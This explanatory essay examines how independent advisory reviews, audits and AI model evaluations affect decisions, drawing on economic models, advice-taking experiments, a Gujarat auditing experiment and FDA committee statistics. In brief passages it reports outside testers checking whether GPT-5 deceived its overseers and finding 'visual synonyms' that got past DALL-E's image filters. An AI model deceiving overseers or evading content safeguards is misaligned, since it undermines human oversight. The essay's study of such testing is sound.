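# How independent advisory reviews influence formal decisions in high-stakes organisations

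## What an advisory review is and how it can change a decision

An independent advisory review is an assessment of a pending decision by people who are not responsible for that decision and cannot make it themselves. Drug regulators, defence ministries, space agencies and AI companies ask for such reviews when a mistake could do great harm. The decision-maker, the person or body with the authority to act, hears the advice and then makes the formal decision, which is the recorded choice to approve, launch, adopt or release.

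Suppose a product team at an AI company has finished a new model and wants to release it on the first of the month. Outside testers have tested it for two weeks and reported several faults. An internal committee, none of whose members worked on the model, has read their report alongside the team's own results and recommends release once the team repairs the worst fault. An executive reads the recommendation, talks to the head of the product team, and makes the decision. The model is released nine days late with that fault repaired.

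The sequence of events doesn't show whether the reviewers changed the outcome. The product team might have found the same fault by itself, and the executive might have wanted the nine days for commercial reasons.

### Kinds of review

The outside testers in this example could have been doing several different jobs. A red team attacks a system, plan or judgement to find its faults. Wired-Gov's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026), a notice about the UK Ministry of Defence's manual on the practice, describes red teaming as the independent use of structured and critical thinking techniques to help someone decide better. But work called red teaming is not always independent. The third edition of the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2024) moves away from separate red teams, the subject of the centre's earlier guide, and teaches a "red team mindset" instead. A planner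 who uses that mindset to attack her own plan may well improve it, but nobody outside the decision has reviewed it.

In an external evaluation, an outside body tests the system with its own methods and reports what it measured. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gives examples in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Before it released GPT-5, outside organisations measured, among other things, how well the model worked alone on long tasks, whether it deceived its overseers and how far it could help with cyberattacks. Some of them tested versions without the usual safeguards. OpenAI separates this from expert probing, in which specialists work through their own scenarios and score how useful the model's guidance was.

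In a methodology review, outsiders check how an organisation tested and reasoned, without repeating the tests. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. The worry was that a malicious user might retrain it to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Testing this took large experiments that few outsiders have the equipment to run, so OpenAI ran them and asked outsiders to criticise the methods and results over several weeks. Such a review takes fewer resources than an independent evaluation, but it leaves the reviewers more dependent on what the company shows them.

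Advisory panels are groups of experts who answer an authority's questions. The U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), the chapter of American law that governs many such panels, limits them to advice and leaves every decision to the responsible official or agency. Under that chapter, a committee made up wholly of federal employees is not an advisory committee. It is closer to an internal review body, a committee or team inside the organisation that assesses a decision but does not run the project. The British defence ministry's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge is one such body, and it gives the defence secretary independent advice, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023). Several AI companies have internal chains of review that end with an executive, as in the example.

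A parallel review runs alongside the official process and addresses the same question, with or without official standing. For example, engineers in another division would have conducted a parallel review if they had written their own assessment of the launch and sent it to the executive.

A regulator's approval differs from all of these in legal force, because the applicant may not go ahead without it. A drug manufacturer, for example, needs the approval of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's committees of outside experts may recommend for or against a drug, but the agency need not follow their advice, as Chester explains in *Advisory Committees*.

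Audits are harder to separate from advice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims that gives assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. An auditor mostly serves outsiders who will rely on the result, while an adviser serves the person who has to choose, but one piece of work can do both. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methodology of a report by the AI company Anthropic on how much danger its models pose. Brundage and colleagues also count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. That classification sits a little oddly with their remark that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, does not yet exist.

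### Five routes from a review to a decision

The simplest way a review can change a decision is by changing what the decision-maker believes. An executive who thought the safeguards would hold reads that the testers broke them in an afternoon, and changes her mind. For this to alter her decision, the finding has to be new to her and serious enough to matter to the choice, and she has to trust the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to make sure such results mean much outside the settings of the test. An executive who agrees has a reason to discount both alarming and reassuring results, but may be tempted to discount only the alarming ones.

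Reviews also take time, and delay can change a decision even when the advice persuades nobody. New evidence may come in, or a rival's product may fail in public. At AI companies, however, the launch schedule often limits the review instead. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release but, NPR reports, got four, and it cut the scope of its work to fit. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. When the company fixes the launch date and reviewers reduce their work to meet it, the review has little chance to delay the launch.

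A decision-maker can also say yes with conditions. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how outside testers found a class of "visual synonyms" that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures in DALL-E, the company's image generator. OpenAI strengthened the defences before releasing the system. Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have also found problems that developers fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues. Because all these systems were released, a tally of releases and refusals would miss the changes made to them. The developers' own staff might in time have caught some of the same faults.

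Sometimes the advice reaches someone else who can stop the decision-maker's plan. An executive may dismiss a report that alarms a board member. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of AI companies give full reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. This would give people with veto power information to act on, but the proposal isn't evidence that a board has ever done so. In drug regulation this is routine: the committee gives its opinion on a drug the manufacturer wants to sell, and the agency can refuse approval.

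Publicity makes advice harder to ignore. An official who publicly overrules a panel has to explain why to patients, journalists and legislators, and may prefer not to. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (1992), the FDA set up its committees partly as a forum for public discussion and partly to lend credibility to its decisions. The second purpose deserves some suspicion, because a favourable review can help an organisation defend a choice it had already made, changing how people receive the decision but not the decision itself. Publicity also has less influence when the organisation controls publication, as OpenAI does through contracts that require outside testers to get its approval before publishing.

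### Agreement, uptake and influence

Three measures of a review's success are easy to confuse. The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the advice, whatever the reason. Uptake is the share of a review's recommendations that the organisation adopts. Influence is the difference between the decision taken and the one the same people would have taken without the review.

A review's influence is the difference between the decision made with it and the decision that would have been made without it. No record contains the second decision, because it never happened. Anyone who has the papers can check whether the actual decision agrees with the advice, but agreement does not show that the review changed the decision.

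Suppose a company makes ten release decisions in two years and asks the same outside panel to review each one. The panel recommends release seven times and a hold three times. The company follows all seven recommendations to release and two of the three to hold, so the agreement rate is 90 per cent. The panel also recommends 40 repairs and safeguards, and the company adopts 24 of them, an uptake of 60 per cent.

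Suppose an observer could see what the company would have done without the panel. The seven releases would still have gone out. The company would have held one of the two held launches anyway, because its engineers had found the fault a week earlier. Twenty of the 24 adopted recommendations were already on the engineers' list. The other four all concerned the launch that went ahead against the panel's advice, and they led the company to release that model to a few hundred users instead of to everyone. So the panel changed two of the ten decisions, the other held launch and this limited release, although the release counts as a failure in the agreement rate.

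Counting adopted recommendations can also understate a review's influence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer who expects an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. The reviewers then find few problems and make few recommendations, so an outsider who relies on the count will conclude that the review had no effect.

An advantage of uptake is that an organisation can record it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI recorded which of the outside reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. Readers can see from such a record that the reviewers were heard, and can judge whether the reasons are good.

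### Four facts to ask of any review

Much about a review's prospects follows from who commissioned it, what it could see, who received it, and whether anyone had to answer it.

Whoever commissions a review usually chooses both the reviewers and the question. According to Chester, the FDA division reviewing a drug generally decides whether a committee meeting is necessary, then prepares the briefing materials and the questions. A committee can answer a question honestly without addressing the main difficulty if the question leaves it out.

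Reviewers' access limits what they can find. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would send embedded evaluators, assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors may ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams, which also affects how the review is commissioned. (The magazine's parent organisation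 has sued OpenAI.) These limits don't make the assessors' findings false, but a finding of no problems is weaker evidence if the assessors could not question everyone.

Which of the five routes are open depends on who receives the review. A memo sent only to the head of the project can do little except change that person's mind. Sending it to the board makes a veto possible, and publishing it can cause embarrassment. According to the terms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of the four organisations at OpenAI, plans to publish two reports, though OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material.

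People probably forget the duty to answer more often than any other fact about advisory reviews. Under the U.S. Code, when a presidential advisory committee submits a public report, the President or a delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction within a year. The President can still reject everything in the report, but someone has to read it closely enough to write the reply. OpenAI voluntarily gave the same kind of reply on gpt-oss.

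### What different kinds of evidence can show

Experiments come closest to measuring influence. A researcher can give advice to some subjects, withhold it from others and compare their choices. The choices made without advice supply the missing *d*₀. But the subjects are seldom executives with a launch date and a career at stake. Theoretical models are even further from practice. They give the conditions under which a decision-maker should listen to an adviser, provided their assumptions about what the adviser knows and wants are right.

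Comparisons of an agency's decisions with the advice it received can cover hundreds of real cases, but they measure only how often the two agree. The results also depend on which cases the agency referred and what it disclosed. Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* reports that 114 of 482 new drugs and biologics went to a committee before approval, and there is no reason to think those 114 were typical. The FDA publishes its reasons when it approves a drug but gives no information on drugs it does not approve, so the hardest cases to study are those where a committee's opposition helped prevent approval. This is a good reason to examine the deliberations as well as the outcomes, as Daval and Kesselheim do in their report on the FDA's committees.

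Accident inquiries can reconstruct in detail who knew what before a disaster. But because they start from a disaster, they miss the warnings that people heeded, and every witness already knows the outcome. Records that an archive or a court opens years later often date from before anyone knew the outcome. Historians can sometimes use these records to establish that a decision-maker received a review, and even that he marked it up, but they will rarely find out what people said about it informally.

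AI companies choose what goes into their own release documents. Brundage and colleagues found that public reporting on outside assessments was sparse and inconsistent as of December 2025, with some companies not even naming the evaluators they had used. Testimony and press reports can supply the motives that official papers usually omit, but their sources may be protecting a reputation or airing a grievance. Access agreements and laws specify precisely what reviewers may see and who must reply to them, but they don't show whether the reviewers looked or whether the reply affected the decision.

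## Theory and experiments on when advice is followed

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. They explain the gap between the two by differences in what people know. An executive who signs a release has formal authority, but she may have little real authority if everything she knows about the product comes from the team that wants to ship it.

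Their model has a boss and a subordinate who can carry out at most one of several projects that look identical at first. Some are so bad that neither person would choose a project blindly. The subordinate studies the projects and, with probability *e*, learns what each would yield. The boss does the same independently and succeeds with probability *E*. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only he succeeds, he recommends the project he likes best and she approves it, because on average it is still worth something to her and a blind choice could be disastrous. If both fail, no project goes ahead.

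Let *B* be the boss's gain from her own favourite, and α the share of that gain she can expect from his. Before the cost of her own study, her expected gain is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Suppose the decision-maker learns the payoffs 20 per cent of the time, her adviser learns them 80 per cent of the time, and α is 0.6. She makes her own choice in 20 per cent of cases and approves his proposal in 64 per cent. Her expected gain is about 58 per cent of what she would get if she always knew the payoffs. Although she can always overrule him, he controls more than three times as many decisions as she does.

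In these terms, an independent review is a way to raise *E* without the boss having to study the product herself. When *E* is low, the people who make the proposal hold real authority. Aghion and Tirole discuss how *E* is kept low by overload, where the boss has too many decisions to study any of them well, and by urgency, where she has no time to look. They remark that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to approve a document if they get involved only once it is finished. A reviewer who starts a week before launch is in much the same position.

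An uninformed boss can still protect herself if one of the projects would do her real harm and the subordinate can prove which ones would not. She can refuse to approve any proposal until he proves it is harmless. This works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the listener can verify without effort. A team's assurance that it tested thoroughly is soft information, and demanding more assurances doesn't help her.

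A better-informed boss also overrules her subordinate more often, which gives him less reason to study the projects and may leave her with fewer good proposals. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement, and closer checks make people behave better. Safety review seems to combine the two. Checking whether the team ran the tests it promised is monitoring and should make the team more careful. But if reviewers second-guess every design choice, the team may put less thought into the design.

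The subordinate may also withhold information that would help the boss's own study. If he shares it, she is more likely to learn the payoffs and pick her own favourite project, which gives him only a share β of the benefit he would get from his. If he keeps quiet, she is more likely to depend on him, and he gets his favourite whenever his own study succeeds, which happens with probability *e*. So he shares the information only if β is greater than *e*. For example, a well-prepared team (*e* = 0.8) whose aims differ from the executive's (β = 0.3) will say as little as it can. If the subordinate had the final say, he would gain from her knowing more, since she could suggest a project when his own study failed but could not overrule him. Engineers will therefore probably tell more to a reviewer who reports only to them than to one who reports to the executive, even though the executive needs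 the information.

### Why advice loses detail

The recommendation in that model is a single project, which the boss accepts or rejects. Reviewers usually know more than that, for instance how serious a fault is and how sure they are of it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much of an adviser's knowledge reaches a decision-maker who wants somewhat different things. In their model, the adviser knows a number and sends a message about it, and the decision-maker then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk, because sending the message doesn't itself affect either side's payoff and the listener cannot check it. They proved that, once each side correctly anticipates the other, the adviser in effect reports only which of several bands the number falls in.

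Suppose the severity of a product's faults is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The executive wants a level of precaution equal to the severity. The reviewer, who will take some blame for an accident but gets no share of the sales, wants precaution to be 0.1 higher. Each person's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the level chosen and the level they want. If the executive believed exact figures, the reviewer would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. The executive would learn to subtract 0.1, the reviewer would start reporting 0.7, and so on. Because these adjustments would never settle, the reviewer cannot credibly report the exact severity.

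A reviewer who wants more precaution than the executive can still report credibly by using two broad categories. Suppose severity is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the executive wants precaution to equal severity, and the reviewer wants 0.1 more. The reviewer calls everything below 0.3 "minor" and everything above it "serious", and the executive responds with the middle of each band, 0.15 or 0.65. When severity is exactly 0.3, the reviewer wants precaution of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either response. Below that point the reviewer prefers the response to "minor", and above it the response to "serious", so the reviewer gains nothing by misreporting. If the two sides differ by only 0.02, the reviewer can credibly use as many as five bands. If they differ by 0.25 or more, there is only one band, and the report contains no information.

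A reviewer who is too lenient, perhaps in the hope of being hired again, conveys as little detail as one who is too cautious. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such banded reports exist, but they supplied a correct proof, so the result still holds.

The result depends on the adviser being free to lie. In the other main family of models, advisers can withhold information but cannot falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces these models to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. A red team that gives an executive a recording of the safeguards failing fits this second family, because she can replay the recording whatever she thinks of the red team's motives. A reviewer who offers an overall judgement that the launch is too risky needs the executive's trust, and the executive may reasonably learn only whether the reviewer is worried.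 This might be one reason so much advice is reduced to a yes or a no, though busy people also prefer short advice.

### What a review is worth

Even a yes or no can be valuable if the reviewer is accurate enough. Suppose that one release in ten has a serious flaw, and that a reviewer catches 70 per cent of the flawed releases and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the sound ones. For 1,000 releases, the results would be as follows.

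| | Warning | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

A warning raises the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to about 44 per cent (70 in 160), while a clean result lowers it to about 4 per cent (30 in 840).

Suppose that a delay costs 5, in millions of pounds or any other unit, and prevents a harm of 40 if the release is flawed. Delaying is then worthwhile when the chance of a flaw is above 5/40, or 12.5 per cent. Without a review, the executive should launch every release, because the expected loss is 4 per release, compared with 5 for delaying. With the review, she delays the 16 per cent of releases that draw a warning and launches the rest. Averaged over all releases, the delays cost 0.8 and the missed flaws cost 1.2. The total is 2, half the expected loss without the review, so the review is worth up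 to 2 per release.

Ignoring any warning in the table is the worse choice, even though more than half of them are false alarms. An executive who ignored them all could still say afterwards, truthfully, that the reviewer was usually wrong.

Now suppose the executive bears only a fifth of the harm from a flaw, with customers and bystanders bearing the rest, but still bears the whole loss from a delay. Her loss from a flaw falls from 40 to 8, so delaying is worthwhile for her only if the chance of a flaw is above 62.5 per cent. When the reviewer warns her, she fully believes the warning and raises her estimate to 44 per cent, but she still launches. Everyone's combined expected loss therefore stays at 4. Her agreement rate would still look respectable at 84 per cent, because she launches after each of the 840 clean results, even though the review has no influence on her decisions.

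After a warning she expects to lose 3.5 by launching and 5 by waiting, so she launches, but a small change could make her wait. She would wait if the embarrassment of overruling the reviewer in public, and having to explain it, added more than 1.5 to her loss from launching. Even without that added loss, she would wait if the reviewer's false-alarm rate fell from 10 per cent to below about 4.7 per cent, because a warning would then mean a chance of a flaw above 62.5 per cent.

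The review can also be at fault. Suppose the company allows two days instead of two weeks and shows the reviewer a cut-down version of the product, so that the detection rate falls to 10 per cent while the false alarm rate stays the same. The reviewer now warns about 10 of the 100 flawed releases and 90 of the 900 sound ones. A release has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw with or without a warning, so the executive learns nothing from the signed report. Each ten points of detection lost adds 0.35 to the expected loss, until the detection rate falls to about 13 per cent and a warning is no longer worth acting on. An executive will rarely have a measured detection rate for her reviewers, so she may not notice how far it has fallen.

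### How far people move towards advice

The executive in these calculations revises her beliefs correctly. Psychologists have studied whether real people do, mostly with what they call the judge–adviser system. A participant, the judge, estimates some number, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. Researchers compute the weight of advice:

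weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

A judge who first guesses 300 kilometres, is advised 400 and settles on 340 has moved 40 of the 100 kilometres towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.4. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it fully.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, reported four studies, three on how much weight people gave advice and one on what they would pay for it. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions, which Yaniv and Kleinberger call egocentric discounting. People also formed views of advisers quickly and revised them unevenly, so an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

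This unevenness hurts the reviewer in the worked example, whose 160 warnings included 90 false alarms. An executive who judges the reviewer by how the warnings turned out will probably stop listening long before she should. Correct warnings may not help the reviewer much either, because when the team repairs the flaw, there is no accident to point to as evidence.

The largest pooled estimate of the weight of advice covers 129 samples with 17,296 participants and puts the average at 0.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). If two people's estimates are independent and equally good, it is sensible to average them, which means a weight of 0.5, so most participants would have done better to give the advice more weight. Participants gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers they had reason to think were good, 0.37 to advisers described in neutral terms and 0.32 to advisers described as poor.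 Unknown advisers therefore had little more influence than poor ones, which should concern any organisation whose executives don't know the reviewers it brings in.

When participants knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they moved 35 per cent of the way towards the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55 per cent on matters of opinion or uncertainty. The risk of a launch is uncertain, so executives may be more open to advice than the overall average suggests. But that average may be too high. Statistical tests suggested that studies in which participants gave advice little weight were missing from the published record, and the usual scoring counts a move away from the advice as zero instead of as a negative number.

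Averages also don't show that participants frequently keep their own figure or adopt the adviser's entirely, instead of moving part of the way. A launch decision is often a similar choice between releasing a product and delaying it, although a release to a few hundred users comes close to a partial delay.

Yaniv found in other experiments that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more. The head of a project, who knows the most about it, may therefore be the hardest person for a reviewer to persuade, and is sometimes right to resist. In Yaniv (2012), participants gave outside opinions about the same total weight whether they saw two, four or eight, so adding reviewers may help less than one would hope.

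Within the experiments, discounting advice is a mistake, because participants would earn more if they took more of it. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that the same people also live in a world where trusting too much can end very badly. Sobel and Crawford's model supports this argument. An executive who knows that her reviewer's goals differ from hers ought to discount the reviewer's cheap talk by an amount that depends on the difference. A weight of 0.39 given to advice from a stranger with no stake in the answer cannot show whether she discounts too much.

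*Trust is a two-way street* (2025) examines the adviser's trust in the decision-maker. This trust usually has no bearing on how accurate the advice is, but it may make the decision-maker more willing to follow the advice. If so, red teams start at a disadvantage, because their job is to distrust the work they review.

Laboratory experiments leave out most of what makes advice hard to take in an organisation. Participants usually answer questions about things like the calories in food or the dates of historical events, according to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025), and most of the research comes from Western countries. The judge and the adviser interacted through a computer in 111 of the 129 pooled samples and met face to face in only two. The pooled figures exclude group decisions, although many companies and agencies decide in groups. The adviser has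 typically done the same task as the judge with the same information, whereas an outside reviewer is useful mainly for having seen something the executive has not. The direction of the result probably carries over to executives, but the number is not a reliable forecast of what they will do.

Some organisations try to overcome resistance to criticism by assigning one member to argue against the plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this practice in experiments published in 2001. People who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who faced an assigned devil's advocate, which is a reason to doubt that organisations can get the benefit of disagreement by assigning someone to disagree. But the researchers measured the quality of people's thinking, which can improve without changing their decision to go ahead with a plan.

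### Who chooses, pays and checks the reviewer

Much better evidence about reviews in real institutions comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked for two years with the state's pollution regulator to change the rules for environmental auditors. These auditors act as advisers. They measure a plant's pollution, recommend improvements to its owner and report to the regulator, but the owner decides how much to pollute and the regulator decides whether to punish.

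Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because inspections were failing to enforce pollution standards. Every year, each plant with a high potential for pollution had to hire an auditor, who visited three times and filed a report. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. These safeguards were strict on paper, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

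A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees in travel, sampling and laboratory work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, some auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports useless and gave them little more than a cursory formal check. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.

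The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work. They also sent a second team, from an independent engineering college, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings without notice, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the second team's got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

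Towards the end of the second year, second teams also visited a sample of the plants under the old rules and found that auditors had invented readings on a large scale. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the second teams' readings were over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to pass without standing out, compared with 19 per cent of the second teams' figures. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

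The new rules cut that false reporting by about four-fifths but did not end it. For airborne particles, 39 per cent of the auditors' readings under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the second teams' readings.

Some firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, 9 out of 42 in the first year and 15 out of 34 in the second. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare each firm with itself to see whether the better-paid scheme had simply attracted more honest auditors. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. A stricter comparison, which also accounts for the second team's reading at each plant, points the same way but is less certain (a *p*-value of 0.12). Overall, the evidence suggests that the terms of the job mattered more than the character of the auditors.

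Plants under the new rules then reduced their pollution. The researchers measured actual pollution at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits. Excluding plants that received extra inspections in a separate experiment, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules than under the old ones. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the average difference comes from some very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had a history of violations and the readings looked genuine.

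The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, and the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant less than 50 per cent over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, compared with over 70 per cent for plants at more than ten times the limit. So honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the owner expected the regulator to act on them. Like the executive who bears a fifth of the harm, the owner of a plant slightly over the limit could believe the auditor's figures and still have little reason to spend money on reducing pollution.

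The plants under the old rules show roughly what the others would have emitted without the reform. The comparison is between honest and corrupt audits, so it measures the effect of making a review trustworthy rather than the effect of having one.

The experiment also tested four changes together because the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues think that some would fail alone. Auditors could accept higher pay and still invent figures if nobody checked their work. Checks would be weak if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus in particular had an effect, since the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began, at the start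 of the second year. However, every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that season could be responsible.

A tentative calculation puts the reform's costs at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300, though Duflo and colleagues warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They add that two years may be too short a test, since the second teams could eventually start colluding with the auditors they check.

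It is unclear how far the result applies beyond Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire its own auditor, and the same conflict of interest arises when an AI company selects and pays its evaluators. An agency that appoints its own expert panel, as the FDA does, at least prevents the applicant from choosing its reviewers. But the whole reform would be hard to copy in either setting. The second teams could return to the same chimney within days, repeat the reading with the same equipment and compare it with a legal limit. A judgement that a new product is safe enough to launch can't be checked this way, and an organisation that wanted to pay reviewers for accuracy might have to wait years to learn who was right.

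## Counts of advice against decisions

Researchers can soon tell whether an authority followed a panel's advice, though it may take years to learn whether the panel was right about a drug. The most thorough counts of how often advice is followed cover the FDA, whose advisory committees usually vote in public. Ma, Singh and colleagues explain in *FDA Advisory Committee Outcomes* that FDA staff review a company's application before the committee meets and weigh the committee's vote before the agency decides.

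### How often the FDA follows its committees

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared 376 committee votes from 2008 to 2015 with the agency's later decisions. The FDA acted in line with 78 per cent of the votes. According to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019), it was stricter than the committee in 62 of the other 83 cases and more lenient in 21. Most of the 62 stricter decisions held back a new product that the committee had supported. The agency later approved 29 of those products, and counting them as agreement would raise the rate of agreement to about 86 per cent. But the agency presumably also approved some products later that it and the committee had both turned down, and counting those as disagreement would lower the rate again.

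Safety measures for products already on sale, such as new warnings or a withdrawal, followed a different pattern. The FDA departed from the committee in 13 of 27 such votes, and in 12 of those 13 it did not take the recommended step within a year. Zhang and colleagues, quoted in BioWorld, suggest that the agency needs more certainty than its committees do before taking any new action. This would explain why it was slower than the committees both to let products onto the market and to restrict them afterwards.

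*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. Many of these meetings included no vote on a regulatory decision. Daval and colleagues also excluded ties, votes that a later vote replaced and a few cases they couldn't classify, which left 298 votes to compare with the agency's actions. By the end of November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 262 of them, or 88 per cent.

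Zhang and colleagues included medical devices, unlike Daval and colleagues, and their study period began two years earlier. The earlier start matters because almost half of the cases in which the FDA was stricter than a favourable committee date from 2008 and 2009, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. Zhang and colleagues also counted only what the agency did within a year, while Daval and colleagues checked first approvals of drugs both after a year and in November 2022.

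| First approvals of drugs, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Committee against, FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Agreement | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

The extra time hardly changes the total number of disagreements, so it can't account for much of the gap between 78 and 88 per cent. It does reverse their direction. After one year, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that a committee supported and approved eight that a committee opposed. By November 2022 the figures were five and 20, so the agency went from looking stricter than the committees to looking more lenient. A third study, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also suggests that the years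 covered help explain the gap. It used a one-year limit and still found 85 per cent agreement across 88 drug meetings.

When the FDA approves a drug years after an advisory committee voted against it, the agency may not be overruling the committee's advice. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, which is long enough for new evidence to arrive. According to RAPS, Genevieve Kanter of the University of Southern California suggested that the agency's real question to its committees seems to be "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?"

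A yes-or-no count of whether an agency followed advice can badly misrepresent advice to delay a decision. The FDA's committee on cancer drugs voted to defer a new use of pembrolizumab, for a type of breast cancer, until further trial results came in. The FDA waited for the results and then approved the use. The same committee had earlier voted that approval of selinexor, another cancer drug, should wait for trial results, but the FDA approved it before they were available. A simple comparison of votes with outcomes would record both as approvals against the committee's advice, although the FDA followed that advice for pembrolizumab.

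The 2022 totals also leave out the first votes on eight drugs that went to a committee twice. For six of them, including the diabetes drug dapagliflozin, the committee voted against approval the first time and in favour the second, and the FDA then approved the drug. The first votes may have delayed approval until the case for these drugs was stronger, which would make them some of the strongest examples of influence in the data set. But the FDA might have refused the drugs at that stage anyway.

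### Agreement without influence

Committees could have changed many decisions or none and still have an 88 per cent agreement rate. In the table below, the numbers of drugs considered and approved come from Daval and colleagues' count of first approvals. The last two columns are invented and show two versions of what the FDA might have done if no committee had met.

| Committee's vote | Drugs | Approved | Approved without a committee, if it changed nothing | Approved without a committee, if it changed 30 decisions |
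|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 147 | 142 | 142 | 132 |
| Against | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 207 | 162 | 162 | 172 |

In the last column, the committee's support got ten drugs approved and its opposition kept 20 off the market. A researcher who had only the votes and the decisions could not distinguish this version from the one in which the committees made no difference, because the agreement rate is 182 in 207 in both.

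Two competent groups can be expected to agree often when they read the same trial results. If a committee and an agency never spoke to each other, and each reached the best-supported conclusion in 94 per cent of cases, with independent mistakes, they would agree in about 89 per cent of cases. Even an agency that ignored the evidence and approved drugs at random, at the rate recorded in the table, would match the committees about 62 per cent of the time, because both favour approval more often than not.

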